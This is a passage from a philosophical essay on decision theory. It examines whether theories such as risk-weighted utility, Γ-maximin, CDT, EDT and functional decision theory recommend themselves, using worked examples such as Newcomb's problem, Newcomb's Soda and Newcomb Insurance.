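The second row, for example, comes to −1 + (3/4)³ × 2 + (1/4)³ × 1 = −9/64. The remaining two policies, which decline the first bet and accept a repeated second one, are worth −0.55 and −0.63. Declining everything therefore ranks first, and the agent's own theory leads it to do this. The theory recommends itself for this range even though the agent forgoes a guaranteed profit whenever the bets are opposites.

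Pettigrew compares only policies that the agent could carry out. This excludes the better policy of accepting both bets when they are opposite and declining both when the first is repeated, which would be worth (1/2)³ × 1 = 0.125. The first bet is the same in either case, so the agent would have to know in advance which bet was coming second.

An agent that keeps track of its total winnings would still get the certain profit when it knows that the bets are opposites, so the example is less damaging to the theory than it might seem. After accepting the first bet, the agent would see that the second guarantees it a profit of 1, and would accept that too. When it doesn't know which bet is coming next, though, this agent also declines everything, because if it took the first bet, it would then accept an opposite bet and refuse a repeated one, and that policy is worth −0.14.

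The result also depends on the odds. If the opposite pair is more than about 58% likely, that second policy is worth more than 0, and the theory no longer recommends itself.

### How the test works

Pettigrew's general test works in the same way as the comparison of betting policies, but with a much wider range of problems. Pettigrew calls the choice among theories a *meta decision problem*. It takes four steps to set up:

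1. The options are decision theories, each combined with the agent's own probabilities and, where the theory needs one, a risk function.
2. A state specifies which ordinary problem the agent will face, what the world is like, and which option the agent would pick in a tie.
3. The utility of a theory in a state is the utility, in that state, of whatever option the theory leads the agent to pick.
4. The agent assigns probabilities to these states and applies its own theory to the choice.

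In the medical example, a state might be "the choice is between these two medicines, the patient has Illness 2, and ties go to Medicine 1". Following expected utility theory would yield 10 in that state, because it recommends Medicine 2.

Savage-style expected utility theory always passes. The expected utility of using a theory is the average, over the problems the agent might face, of the expected utility of what the theory picks in each:

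EU(theory) = Σ P(problem) × EU(the theory's pick in that problem)

In any problem, no rival's pick has a higher expected utility than the pick of an expected utility maximizer with the same probabilities. So the maximizer's average is at least as high as any rival's, whatever probabilities the agent gives to the problems. Pettigrew and colleagues also prove a converse, that a rival does strictly worse if it picks an option with lower expected utility in some set of problems to which the agent gives positive probability.

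The proof assumes that the state of the world does not depend on which theory the agent uses, so it does not cover Newcomb's problem. It does not need the weaker assumption that the problem the agent faces carries no information about the world. If being offered a bet is a sign that the bet is bad, the agent can update on the offer and then maximize, and the result still holds.

### Why risk-weighted utility can fail

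Risk-weighted utility has no such averaging formula, because the weight of an outcome depends on how it ranks among the other possible outcomes. In a small example from Pettigrew's 2022 post, the agent has r(p) = p², and there are two equally likely states and two equally likely problems.

| Problem | Option | State 1 | State 2 | REU when facing the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | a | 3 | 6 | 3.75 |
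| First | b | 2 | 8 | 3.50 |
| Second | a | 4 | 19 | 7.75 |
| Second | b | 7 | 9 | 7.50 |

The agent picks option a in both problems. Before it knows which one it will face, following its own theory gives it an equal chance of 3, 4, 6 or 19, with an REU of 4.875. A rule that picks b in both problems gives it an equal chance of 2, 7, 8 or 9, with an REU of 5.125. The 19 accounts for most of the difference. In the second problem, the agent has a 1/2 chance of getting 19 and gives the improvement from 4 to 19 a weight of 1/4. Across both problems, the chance is only 1/4, and the agent gives the improvement from 6 to 19 a weight of 1/16.

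Verity's £10 bet on Paolini, which could cost anything up to £10, shows the same effect over a continuous range of prices. Suppose she is still one-third confident that Paolini will win, but now has the risk function r(p) = p². Facing a known price, she would pay up to £10 × (1/3)² = £1.11. If she instructs a delegate to buy at any price up to £k, the REU of those instructions is −k²/18 + k³/1,350, which is negative whenever 0 < k ≤ 10. Even instructions to buy at prices up to £1.11, as she would herself, are worth about −£0.07 to her. So she would tell the delegate never to buy.

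Squaring explains this too. Before she knows the price, she has only a small chance of buying cheaply and winning, and squaring that chance almost eliminates it. But the small chance of buying and losing gets nearly double its ordinary weight. The cubic agent recommended itself for the two Paolini bets but does not recommend itself here. It would pay up to 37p in person, yet it too would want its delegate to buy nothing.

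The Allais preferences cause the same problem for a family of theories. Pettigrew and colleagues imagine an agent who has an 11% chance of facing a choice between Safe, which pays £1 million, and Risky, which pays £5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. If she doesn't face this choice, she receives a fixed sum.

Suppose the fixed sum is £1 million. Instructions to pick Safe then guarantee her £1 million, while instructions to pick Risky give her a 1% chance of nothing, a 10% chance of £5 million and an 89% chance of £1 million. With Allais's preferences, she wants the guarantee. If the fixed sum is zero, instructions to pick Safe give her an 11% chance of £1 million, while instructions to pick Risky give her a 10% chance of £5 million, and she wants the Risky instructions. If she would pick Risky when actually facing the choice, her theory therefore undermines itself in the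 first case, and if she would pick Safe, it does so in the second. If she is indifferent, adding £1 to every Risky outcome breaks the tie and recreates the problem.

People's uncertainty about future decisions may never look like this, so Pettigrew and colleagues also tested risk-weighted utility on choices between two options with two possible states. They varied the probability of the states, the exponent of the risk function (from 0.5 to 2, leaving out 1), and the distribution of the utilities on offer. In all 3,375 combinations, the agent would rather use a slightly different risk function, so the failures are clearly not confined to specially constructed lotteries. Pettigrew and colleagues have no general theorem for risk-weighted utility, so it may still recommend itself under some plausible kinds of uncertainty.

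### Agents without exact probabilities

The cautious agent at the urn in the first section also departed from expected utility, because it valued each bet at its lowest expected payoff across a set of probabilities. This rule, known as Γ-maximin, undermines itself. Suppose the agent is at the same urn and is equally likely to face either of these choices:

| Choice | Option | Amber | Blue | Green | Lowest expected payoff |
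|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | E | £10 | £0 | £0 | £3.33 |
| First | F | £1 | £11 | £1 | £1.00 |
| Second | E | £11 | £1 | £11 | £4.33 |
| Second | F | £0 | £10 | £10 | £6.67 |

An agent using Γ-maximin picks E in the first choice and F in the second. Averaged over the two choices, these picks pay £5 whichever ball comes up. Picking the other option each time would pay an average of £6 whichever ball comes up, so an agent who used Γ-maximin to choose a policy would reject Γ-maximin.

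Two more popular rules for sets of probabilities are more permissive. *E-admissibility* allows an option if at least one probability in the set ranks it best. *Maximality* rejects an option only if some single alternative is better according to every probability in the set. Both rules allow the agent to pick one probability from its set and use it to maximize expected utility in every problem. Both also allow that policy when the agent uses them to choose among policies, as long as the agent considers it possible that the problem it will face is unrelated to the state of the world. So neither rule is strongly self-undermining.

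But they may reject other policies that follow their advice. Suppose an agent has two probabilities for some event, 40% and 60%. It will face one of two choices, each equally likely. In one, it can take £10 or a bet that pays £20 if the event doesn't happen. The other is the same, except that the bet pays if the event does happen. E-admissibility allows both options in each choice. Always taking the £10 is worth £10. According to the 40% estimate, it would be better to bet against the event and otherwise take the £10, which is worth £11. According to the 60% estimate, betting on the event and otherwise taking the £10 is also worth £11. Since neither estimate ranks "always take the £10" first, E-admissibility rejects that policy.

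Maximality does not, because the two estimates favor different alternatives. But it becomes almost as strict if the agent has exact probabilities for the problems it might face and those problems vary enough that ties in expected utility have zero probability. Maximality then allows only policies that match expected utility maximization under some exact probability, which need not be one in the agent's set.

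These results revise an earlier, harsher verdict. *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities* (2022), another of Pettigrew's posts, concluded that all the main rules for sets of probabilities would recommend expected utility maximization with the midpoint of the set over themselves. It assumed that when a rule permits several options, the agent picks one at random. The 2023 draft of *On choosing how to choose* reached much the same conclusion, using a tie-breaker that ignored what the options offered.

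The result depended heavily on that assumption. In the example above, picking at random is worth £10 on both estimates, so E-admissibility rejects it along with the policy of always taking the £10. In their October 2025 paper, Pettigrew and colleagues instead consider each way of picking separately. They conclude that none of the popular rules straightforwardly undermines itself, except Γ-maximin, as the urn example shows. The criticism of E-admissibility and maximality then becomes a question about what they add to expected utility maximization. If an agent must act as though it had settled on one probability, its choices will look just like those of an expected utility maximizer who was free to choose among several probabilities.

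### Replies on behalf of risk-averse agents

David Lewis compared a method that ranks another above itself to a consumer magazine that rates a rival a best buy and itself unacceptable. A defender of risk-weighted utility might respond that the theory applies only to ordinary choices, not to choices among theories. Pettigrew and colleagues answer that the theory's verdicts depend only on probabilities, utilities and risk attitudes. Choosing whether to tell a broker to pick Safe or Risky involves the same probabilities and payoffs as an ordinary choice between lottery tickets, so the defender would have to explain why the theory applies to one and not the other.

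A second response is to change how the agent updates. If its probabilities shifted in the right way when it learned which problem it faced, its later choice would match its earlier policy. But the agent would have to change its probabilities in response to information it considers irrelevant to the state of the world, which is a serious drawback.

Resolute choice is more promising. A resolute agent uses risk-weighted utility once, to choose a policy, and then sticks to it. Buchak discusses this in reply to the philosopher Rachael Briggs, whose objection can be adapted to Yudkowsky's game. Suppose someone offers an agent $1 to leave the switch unset until after the first die roll. If the agent refuses, it must fix the switch before noon. A sophisticated chooser knows that it would set the switch to Y later, so accepting the dollar is worth 455.16 + 1 = 456.16. Fixing the switch at X now is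 worth 457.42, so it refuses. Yet it could have accepted the dollar, set the switch to X anyway, and ended up $1 richer whatever the dice rolls.

Buchak replies that this better course is not available to a sophisticated chooser. It can never choose "wait, then set the switch to X" at a single moment, because before noon it can only choose to wait, and its later self decides the rest. The two selves are like two players who each respond sensibly to the other but reach a result that both consider worse than one they could have reached together. If an agent can instead choose for its whole life, it can be resolute and collect the dollar. Buchak does not decide between these pictures of agency, but argues that Briggs's objection has to combine them, taking sophisticated choice from the first and the availability of the better course from the second.

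Resoluteness removes the conflict between policy and choice, but it makes the choice depend on things that can no longer happen. Two resolute agents with Allais's preferences might both face Safe and Risky, with the same probabilities and prizes. If the choice had not come up, one would have received £1 million and the other nothing. The first must pick Safe and the second Risky. Buchak's theory already lets the value of one outcome depend on what else might have happened, so this may not trouble its defenders. But they need to say when in an agent's life the uncertainty that fixes its policies begins.

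The remaining reply is to deny that planning and acting have to agree. Schwarz calls a plan *choosable* if it would be rational to select it from among all the plans, and *implementable* if, at each choice point, the agent could rationally do what the plan specifies. On this reply, a plan can be choosable without being implementable. This conflicts with the philosopher Brian Weatherson's Single Choice Principle, under which an agent who will make at most one choice should judge it the same way whether it decides in advance or when the time comes. If the agent in Yudkowsky's game may set the switch only once, the principle requires the same setting before noon and at 12:05, but Allais's preferences require different ones.

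The principle is plausible because the agent's choice makes a difference only if the die shows 34 or lower, and by 12:05 the agent knows this has happened. But a risk-averse agent doubts this reasoning. Before noon, it is choosing between prospects that will probably pay nothing, so a slightly larger chance of a prize matters little. At 12:05 it can have $2,400 for certain, and it cares a great deal about keeping that certainty. If it is legitimate to care about the whole spread of outcomes, both choices can be right, because the agent is evaluating a different spread each time.

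This would answer Pettigrew's argument that a correct theory must be permissible to use. The theory would forbid the agent to adopt a certain policy in advance, but would still be correct about what to do at 12:05. The agent would remain reflectively inconsistent, however, because before noon it would pay up to $2.26 to stop itself from making a choice it expects to be correct.

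## Newcomb's problem with advance notice: wanting to bind oneself with no change of preference

The risk-averse agent in Yudkowsky's switch game wants to bind itself because it expects to rank the same two gambles differently at 12:05. A CDT agent that learns about Newcomb's problem in advance also wants to bind itself, and would pay far more to do so, but it does not expect its preferences to change.

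### What one-boxing is worth before the prediction

Suppose a CDT agent learns on Thursday that the Predictor will examine it on Friday, fill box B or leave it empty that day, and offer it the two boxes on Monday. Without a binding resolution, the agent will take both boxes on Monday, because by then it can't affect what is in box B. Yudkowsky imagines that people can make irrevocable resolutions, an ability they first used to stick to diets. Resolving on Thursday to one-box would cause the Predictor to put $1,000,000 in box B. If the Predictor is perfect, the agent ends up with $1,000,000 if it makes the resolution and $1,000 if it doesn't, so it would pay up to $999,000 to make it.

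If the Predictor is right only 90% of the time, the resolution is worth $900,000 and leaving the choice open is worth $101,000, so the agent would pay up to $799,000 for the resolution. The same figures lead an EDT agent to one-box on Monday. The two theories agree on Thursday because a resolution made then both causes the prediction and is evidence about it.

The CDT agent's preferences stay the same from Thursday to Monday, and only what it can still influence changes. On both days it prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000, $1,000,000 to $1,000, and $1,000 to nothing. Once it has made the resolution, it would pay up to $1,000 on Monday to be allowed to take both boxes, but it would have paid just as much on Thursday for an escape clause that the Predictor would not foresee. The hyperbolic discounter, by contrast, had no use for an escape from its arrangement on day 0 but would have given up 10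 units for one by day 10.

### Whether the wish shows dynamic inconsistency

Yudkowsky considers the argument that CDT must be dynamically inconsistent because a CDT agent needs resoluteness in Newcomb's problem. He uses a game from McClennen to explain how a causal theorist could answer it. Row moves first and can trust Column or play safe. Column can then reciprocate or take advantage. Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's.

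| | Column reciprocates | Column takes advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays safe | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever Row does, Column gets 1 more by taking advantage. Row foresees this and plays safe, so each gets 2. If Column could commit to reciprocating, and Row knew it, Row would trust and Column would get 3. Column would therefore give up as much as 1 to be able to commit, although it prefers 4 to 3 at every moment. It wants to commit in order to change what Row does, and governments that bind themselves often have the same kind of aim.

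A private resolution would not help Column, because Row would not know about it and would play safe. Column would then reciprocate and get 1, its worst result. The agent with Allais's preferences doesn't need anyone else to know about its resolution, because its conflict is only with itself. According to the causal theorist, the CDT agent on Thursday is like Column in that it wants to commit because of how the commitment will affect the Predictor.

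Yudkowsky responds that paying to decide early is a sign of inconsistency if the dilemma is *time-invariant*, meaning that an agent who takes a given action at a given time gets the same outcome no matter when it decided to take that action. Newcomb's problem is time-invariant because the Predictor foresees last-minute choices as well as resolutions. Someone who one-boxes on Monday on the spur of the moment finds the same $1,000,000 as an agent that paid $999,000 for its resolution on Thursday. McClennen's game may not be time-invariant, since Column might have to do something visible before Row could know its choice.

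The test does separate some cases. Suppose the Predictor were right 99% of the time about people who have made a resolution but only 60% of the time about everyone else. An EDT agent would still one-box on Monday, because one-boxing is worth $600,000 and two-boxing $401,000. But a resolution on Thursday would be worth $990,000, so the agent would pay up to $390,000 for it. Paying for it would not suggest inconsistency, because people who resolve early really would do better.

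The causal theorist can grant that both kinds of one-boxer end up with the same money and still object to the test, because the agent that resolved on Thursday caused the million to be in the box, while the one that decided on Monday only found it there. Since the two decisions have different effects, they are different choices, and an agent can make one without being committed to the other. Yudkowsky thinks this distinction is the quirk that makes CDT inconsistent, but he acknowledges that the dispute is about which differences should count, and that his test counts only differences in outcome.

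Whether CDT meets the definition of dynamic consistency here depends on what "one-box on Monday" means when the agent considers it on Thursday. If it means an act that will happen on Monday, that act cannot influence Friday's prediction, so two-boxing is the better plan by $1,000 on both Thursday and Monday, and CDT is consistent. If it means an intention that the agent forms on Thursday and the Predictor will detect, one-boxing is the better plan on Thursday but not on Monday, and CDT is inconsistent.

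Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* gives an account of binding that supports the causal theorist. On this account, an agent that binds itself turns its future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. A rational agent may therefore end up one-boxing, but in Schwarz's view it can't rationally *decide* to one-box. The agent makes only one decision, on Thursday, so no later decision can conflict with it.

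This explains how a CDT agent can leave $1,000 behind without breaking its own rule. It is less effective as a defence against the charge of inconsistency, which concerns what the agent would choose on Monday if it still had a choice, because it would then choose both boxes. The defence must therefore rely on the fact that what the agent wants does not reverse, and on evaluating Monday's act as an act instead of as an intention.

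### Newcomb's Soda

Yudkowsky supports his test with a case that poses a problem for EDT instead. In *Newcomb's Soda*, an agent is about to drink one of two sodas in a double-blind trial, with an equal chance of each. Chocolate Soda produces a subconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and Vanilla Soda produces one for vanilla. After drinking the soda, the agent picks one of the two ice creams. Everyone who drank Chocolate Soda receives $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who ate chocolate ice cream had drunk Chocolate Soda, and 90% of those who ate vanilla had drunk Vanilla Soda. The agent can't detect its new desire by introspection. If it could, it would already know which soda it had drunk and would learn nothing more from its choice of ice cream.

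When an EDT agent chooses an ice cream after drinking the soda, choosing chocolate would be good news about which soda it drank, so chocolate is worth $900,000 and vanilla $101,000. But a choice it fixes before drinking carries no information about which soda it will get, so fixing chocolate is worth $500,000 and fixing vanilla $501,000. If the agent foresees that it would otherwise eat chocolate, it would pay up to $1,000 to commit to vanilla.

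The table compares the two problems, assuming the Predictor is right 90% of the time. q is the agent's probability that box B is full, and r is its probability that it drank Chocolate Soda.

| Problem | Option | Fixed in advance, by either theory | Chosen at the time, by EDT | Chosen at the time, by CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One-box | $900,000 | $900,000 | q × $1,000,000 |
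| Newcomb's problem | Two-box | $101,000 | $101,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Soda | Chocolate | $500,000 | $900,000 | r × $1,000,000 |
| Newcomb's Soda | Vanilla | $501,000 | $101,000 | r × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

In advance, both theories favor one-boxing and vanilla. When the time comes, CDT agents take both boxes and EDT agents eat chocolate.

Yudkowsky tried the two problems on four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. One took both boxes and vanilla. The other three took one box and also settled on vanilla, although one of them said chocolate first. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that people who one-box need not be reasoning as EDT agents do. Schwarz noticed that many of the one-boxers among his undergraduates would also one-box if both boxes were transparent. EDT agents would then take both, since they can already see what is inside. The students reasoned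 that committing to one-box would make the million likely to be there.

An EDT agent might defend itself by pointing out that deciding to eat vanilla is bad news after drinking the soda but not before. Yudkowsky rejects this excuse because the agent receives the same money whenever it decides. He argues that, in fairness, we should then also reject the CDT agent's excuse that early and late decisions have different effects.

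However, the two cases are not quite parallel. One-boxers average $900,000 whether they decide on Monday or make a resolution on Thursday. In Newcomb's Soda, subjects who choose vanilla on the spot average $101,000, while those who commit to it in advance average $501,000. If we compare groups, then, Newcomb's Soda is not time-invariant, and the EDT agent's excuse holds.

Yudkowsky reaches the opposite verdict by considering one person whose soda stays the same. Deciding late leaves that person no worse off, whichever soda they drank. This is the sensible comparison, because the timing of the decision doesn't affect who gets which soda. But it relies on a judgment about what the decision can influence, and the causal theorist wants to make the same kind of judgment about box B. Yudkowsky says that he has not yet made the case for a test based purely on outcomes, and at that point he stops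 pressing the charge of dynamic inconsistency.

### Preferring another procedure

Yudkowsky's milder charge is that Newcomb's problem makes CDT reflectively inconsistent. On Thursday, the agent can compare its present procedure with one that is identical except that it one-boxes there. If the Predictor is perfect, keeping the present procedure will cause box B to be empty and the agent to get $1,000, while switching will cause box B to be full and the agent to get $1,000,000. The agent might like some third procedure even better, but it would still rather not keep its own.

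The causal theorist's reply does not help here. The agent makes the whole comparison on Thursday and counts only causal consequences. It prefers the new procedure because having it on Friday would have an effect that deciding on Monday would lack, which is the same distinction the causal theorist draws between early and late decisions. Schwarz's account of binding doesn't help either, since an agent that would turn itself into an automaton clearly doesn't want CDT to determine what it does on Monday. So if the causal theorist is right that CDT is dynamically consistent here, Newcomb's problem shows that reflective inconsistency can occur without dynamic inconsistency. The Alphabetical Box also showed this, but it did so by rewarding a procedure as such.

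The agent wants to bind itself only if it expects a prediction that it can still affect. If it first hears of the problem on Monday, switching procedures would gain it nothing and cost it $1,000. Meacham describes a version in which the Predictor acts before the agent is born. A CDT agent can't influence that prediction even if it can bind itself, so it takes both boxes, gets $1,000, and has no reason to want a different procedure from then on.

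An agent that is unsure which problems it will face also has less reason to switch. In Schwarz's *Newcomb's Revenge*, a demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it has detected that the agent would two-box in the *original* Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes in Revenge, but committed one-boxers get $1,000 and committed two-boxers get $1,001,000. Compared with being a two-boxer, being a one-boxer gains $999,000 in the original problem and loses $1,000,000 in Revenge. Schwarz sees no reason to expect one problem more than the other and considers them equally fair, though others may dispute this. The agent in the Thursday case doesn't have this difficulty, because it knows which problem is coming.

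None of this determines which act is rational on Monday. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, explains why by treating decision problems as experiments. One experiment varies the agent's act and holds fixed everything the act can't influence, including the prediction. Two-boxing then yields $1,000 more. Another experiment varies the agent's decision theory, starting from the moment the agent could adopt it. Theories that recommend one-boxing then yield $1,000,000, and theories that recommend two-boxing yield $1,000. Both experiments measure causal effects, and both results are correct. CDT's reflective inconsistency follows from the second result.

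To conclude from this that an agent should one-box on Monday, we need the further premise that the rational act is the one recommended by the most successful theory. Greene accepts this premise. If two agents have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, it would be strange for the more rational one to do worse.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, rejects it. He agrees that an engineer who wants to build a successful agent should consider how others will treat that agent, but he distinguishes this design question from the question of what it is rational to do. The engineer might not need a new decision theory either. A CDT agent that would rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer will refuse to pay, and blackmailers who know this will mostly leave it alone. Schwarz admits that changing an agent's values in this way would not make it one-box, but he thinks Newcomb's problem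 practically never arises.

Pettigrew's argument that a correct theory must be permissible to use would supply a premise like the one Greene needs. His proof that expected utility theory recommends itself does not help defend CDT, because it assumes that the states of the world have the same probabilities whichever theory the agent uses. Whether box B is full or empty, taking both boxes, as CDT recommends, yields $1,000 more than taking only box B. But if the Predictor is right 90% of the time, box B is full for 90% of one-boxers and only 10% of CDT agents, so one-boxers average $799,000 more.

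In Newcomb's Soda, the agent's theory has no effect on which soda the agent drinks, and the proof fails for EDT at a different step. EDT picks chocolate ice cream using probabilities that depend on the act, but under the probabilities the agent had before drinking, the expected payoff of that choice is $1,000 lower. So Pettigrew's worry that theories of this kind undermine themselves is justified in at least these two problems. A CDT agent choosing a theory on Thursday would reject CDT, and an EDT agent choosing one before drinking the soda would reject EDT.

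### Functional decision theory as a theory of commitment

Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares later developed *functional decision theory* (FDT), which is meant to make special commitments unnecessary. As Schwarz describes it, an FDT agent asks what would happen if FDT recommended one option or the other. If FDT recommended two-boxing, the Predictor would have foreseen this and left box B empty. FDT agents therefore one-box without any advance notice, even if they can see the million through a transparent box B and can see what is in the other box too. They would also refuse to pay $1 to a blackmailer who could ruin them, because blackmailers tend to avoid people who would refuse. Schwarz calls such advice insane, since someone already facing blackmail can't choose not to face it. He concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

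The disagreement may be smaller than it seems. Both sides can agree that it is worth committing to one-box before the prediction is made, and committing to refuse blackmail before any threat arrives. Someone might therefore make a single commitment to do, in every situation, whatever they would have wanted to commit to beforehand. Anyone who managed to keep it would behave much like an FDT agent. On this reading, FDT is a theory of which commitments to make, while CDT or EDT remains the theory of how to choose without them. Refusing to pay the blackmailer would then be the unlucky result of a commitment that was worth making.

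Soares and Yudkowsky describe FDT in similar terms, writing that FDT agents "simply act as they would have ideally pre-committed to act" (quoted in Greene). Schwarz likewise sees FDT as one of several theories that generalize the idea of binding oneself in advance.

But reading FDT as a theory of commitments people actually make would change what it recommends. A commitment made on Monday can't influence a prediction made the previous Friday, so on this reading an agent that first hears of the problem on Monday has no reason to one-box. Greene raises this difficulty for McClennen's resolute choosers. Those who had no warning made no resolution, so they take both boxes.

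To match FDT, the theory would have to concern commitments that the agent *would* have made. Meacham's *cohesive decision theory* does this by requiring agents to do what they would have bound themselves to do, judged by their initial beliefs. But Greene points out that if we interpret this theory causally, its advice depends on the agent's initial probability that the prediction has yet to be made. With a perfect Predictor, a policy of one-boxing gains $999,000 if the prediction is still to come and loses $1,000 if it has already been made. The policy is therefore worthwhile only if that probability is above 1 in 1,000. If "initial beliefs" means the beliefs of an agent with no evidence, it is hard to say what the probability should be.

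Some of FDT's recommendations don't correspond to any commitment the agent could have made. In a case from Schwarz, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends that he have them. Yet he could not have influenced his father's decision by making a commitment.

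Those who regard FDT as a rival theory of choice can also use the commitment reading against CDT. CDT evaluates options by what they cause, and by that standard, being a CDT agent is a bad option on Thursday. To do as well as an FDT agent, a CDT agent needs a resolution, a contract or a rewrite. Soares and Yudkowsky object that commitments take foresight and can be expensive. The CDT agent might spend nearly $999,000 to get what an FDT agent gets for free, and if it hears about the problem too late, no commitment will help.

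Meacham's case against excusing agents who can't bind themselves supports this criticism. Letting an agent bind itself adds an option, which makes it a different decision problem. The claim that CDT agents would do well if they could bind themselves is therefore only about a different problem. The excuse would be reasonable if every theory needed binding to avoid bad results, but some theories don't.

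A causal theorist can reply that CDT is a standard for acts. CDT correctly identifies committing as the best act available on Thursday, and taking both boxes as the best act available on Monday to an agent who has not committed. It fails by its own standard only if that standard also applies to having a decision procedure, and Parfit held that a theory of rationality could be correct even if it implies that people should decide in some other way. The causal theorist thereby defends CDT as an account of which acts are rational, but concedes that a CDT agent with advance notice would rather not decide by CDT.

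## Newcomb Insurance with a coin: a plan that cannot be carried out and a binding that would hurt

A CDT agent with advance notice of Newcomb's problem would pay up to $799,000 to bind itself to a later choice. In a two-stage variant of the problem, a CDT agent may be unable to carry out the plan it would choose at the start, yet still be better off not binding itself.

Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, devised the original version, *Newcomb Insurance*, as an objection to CDT. Weirich (2015), in a review of Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, describes its two stages. First, the agent takes either an opaque box or both that box and an empty transparent one. The opaque box contains $100 if the Predictor expected one-boxing, and nothing otherwise. Then, before looking inside, the agent bets on whether the prediction was right. A bet on accuracy wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on error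 wins $75 or loses $25. Ahmed points out that a CDT agent may take both boxes and bet on accuracy, for a total of $25, when one-boxing and betting on error would have guaranteed $75.

In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* (2021), Schwarz lets the agent toss a fair coin in the first stage to decide how many boxes to take. The Predictor always foresees a deliberate choice, including the choice to toss, but not how the coin will land. If the agent tosses, the box is equally likely to be full or empty.

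| Plan | Box holds $100 | Box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet on accuracy | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet on error | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet on accuracy | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet on error | $175 | −$25 |
| Toss, bet on accuracy (average) | $75 | −$25 |
| Toss, bet on error (average) | $125 | $25 |

### Ratifiability

CDT's advice in this game can change as the agent deliberates, because the agent's intentions are evidence about what the Predictor expected. An agent that settles on one-boxing and betting on accuracy concludes that the box is full, in which case two-boxing and betting on error would bring $175 instead of $125. If the agent settles on that plan instead, it concludes that the box is empty and that the plan will lose $25.

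An option is *ratifiable* if it is still best, judged by its causal consequences, on the supposition that the agent chooses it. Schwarz thinks any sensible form of CDT will allow only ratifiable options. He compares *permissive* CDT, which allows all ratifiable options, with *best-equilibrium* CDT, which allows only those with the highest expected utility, calculated for each option on the supposition that the agent chooses it.

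Both forms have defenders. Weatherson (2024) reports in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* that Frank Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson say an agent should pick the better of two ratifiable options, while Jack Spencer and Melissa Fusco would allow either. Weatherson identifies two more families of views on such cases and concludes that "CDT" no longer names a single theory.

None of the four plans without the coin is ratifiable. If the agent plans to one-box, the box is full, and it would get more by two-boxing and betting on error. If it plans to two-box, the box is empty, and it would get more by one-boxing and betting on error. Tossing the coin and betting on error is ratifiable, because it is worth (125 + 25)/2 = $75 and no other plan is worth more when the box is equally likely to be full or empty. But two other plans tie with it, so if the agent thought either prediction even slightly more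 likely, no plan would be ratifiable.

### Choosing one stage at a time

Suppose the agent chooses its first move now and its bet later. If it deliberately takes one box or both, it will be sure that the Predictor foresaw this, so it will bet on accuracy. If it tosses the coin, the prediction is as likely to be wrong as right, so it will bet on error.

| First move | Bet that follows | Box holds $100 | Box is empty | Value if the agent chooses it |
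|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | Accuracy | $125 | −$75 | $125 |
| Toss | Error | $125 | $25 | $75 |
| Two-box | Accuracy | $25 | $25 | $25 |

All three first moves are ratifiable. One-boxing has become ratifiable because the agent can no longer combine two-boxing with a bet on error. Permissive CDT allows any of the three moves, while best-equilibrium CDT requires one-boxing, which leads to $125. So a best-equilibrium agent would toss the coin when choosing a whole plan, but is not allowed to toss it when choosing only its first move. Schwarz calls such a plan choosable but not implementable.

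Permissive CDT does let the agent carry out its plan, but it also lets the agent two-box for $25. Another of Ahmed's puzzles, *Psycho Insurance*, shows how much money this permissiveness might cost. Pressing a button loses $1 if a reliable predictor expected it and wins $1 otherwise. The agent can then bet on the prediction, winning $0.50 if it was accurate and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. An agent that has settled on pressing expects to lose $0.50 overall, but believes that not pressing would now lose $1.50, because the prediction would be wrong and the agent would lose the bet. Permissive CDT therefore seems to allow a sure loss, while best-equilibrium CDT requires the agent not to press, which wins $0.50 if the predictor is right. In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz takes this as a reason to prefer best-equilibrium CDT.

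But Schwarz also questions whether pressing is ratifiable, and his doubt applies to Newcomb Insurance too. The doubt is about what an agent would believe after doing something it did not expect to do. A two-boxer in the ordinary Newcomb's problem is confident that the opaque box is empty. If it had taken only that box, it might have expected to find a million dollars, or it might have been still confident that the box was empty. Schwarz finds the second answer defensible.

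If that answer is right, an agent set on one-boxing in Newcomb Insurance would still believe the box was full if it two-boxed. It would then bet that the Predictor had erred and collect $175, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. Two-boxing fails for a similar reason, which leaves only the coin toss, as in the plan. Planning and acting therefore differ only if the agent would still trust the Predictor after surprising itself. Schwarz says only that the agent should "arguably" one-box.

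### Why binding would hurt

Under that assumption, Schwarz concludes that an agent with the power to bind its later choice should not use it. An agent that chooses both moves together can't stably intend to one-box, so it tosses the coin and has only an even chance of a full box. If the agent could decide before the prediction whether to have this power, it would pay up to $50 not to have it.

Controlling both moves does not make the agent worse off for any given contents of the box. If the box is full, the plan and the separate choices both average $125. If it is empty, the plan averages $25, while one-boxing and betting on accuracy loses $75. But an agent that controls both moves is less likely to find a full box, and this outweighs the benefit of control.

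Once the Predictor has acted, Schwarz's advice is harder for a CDT agent to follow. An agent confident of one-boxing thinks the box is full, so it would gain $50 by binding itself to two-box and bet on error. If it can bind itself this way, it can no longer be confident of one-boxing, even if it intends not to use that power.

### Two principles of dynamic consistency

Philosophers have at least two requirements in mind when they ask whether CDT is dynamically consistent. The *implementation principle* requires that an agent can rationally carry out any plan it could rationally choose. The *continuation principle* requires that a choosable plan stays choosable as the agent carries it out, which is the definition from the first section. Schwarz notes that the continuation principle is more popular, but he doesn't see its appeal unless the implementation principle also holds. He sees no reason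 why an agent should keep approving of a plan while carrying it out if carrying it out would be irrational.

Newcomb Insurance violates only the implementation principle. A best-equilibrium agent may not toss the coin, but if it did, it would still be right to bet on error.

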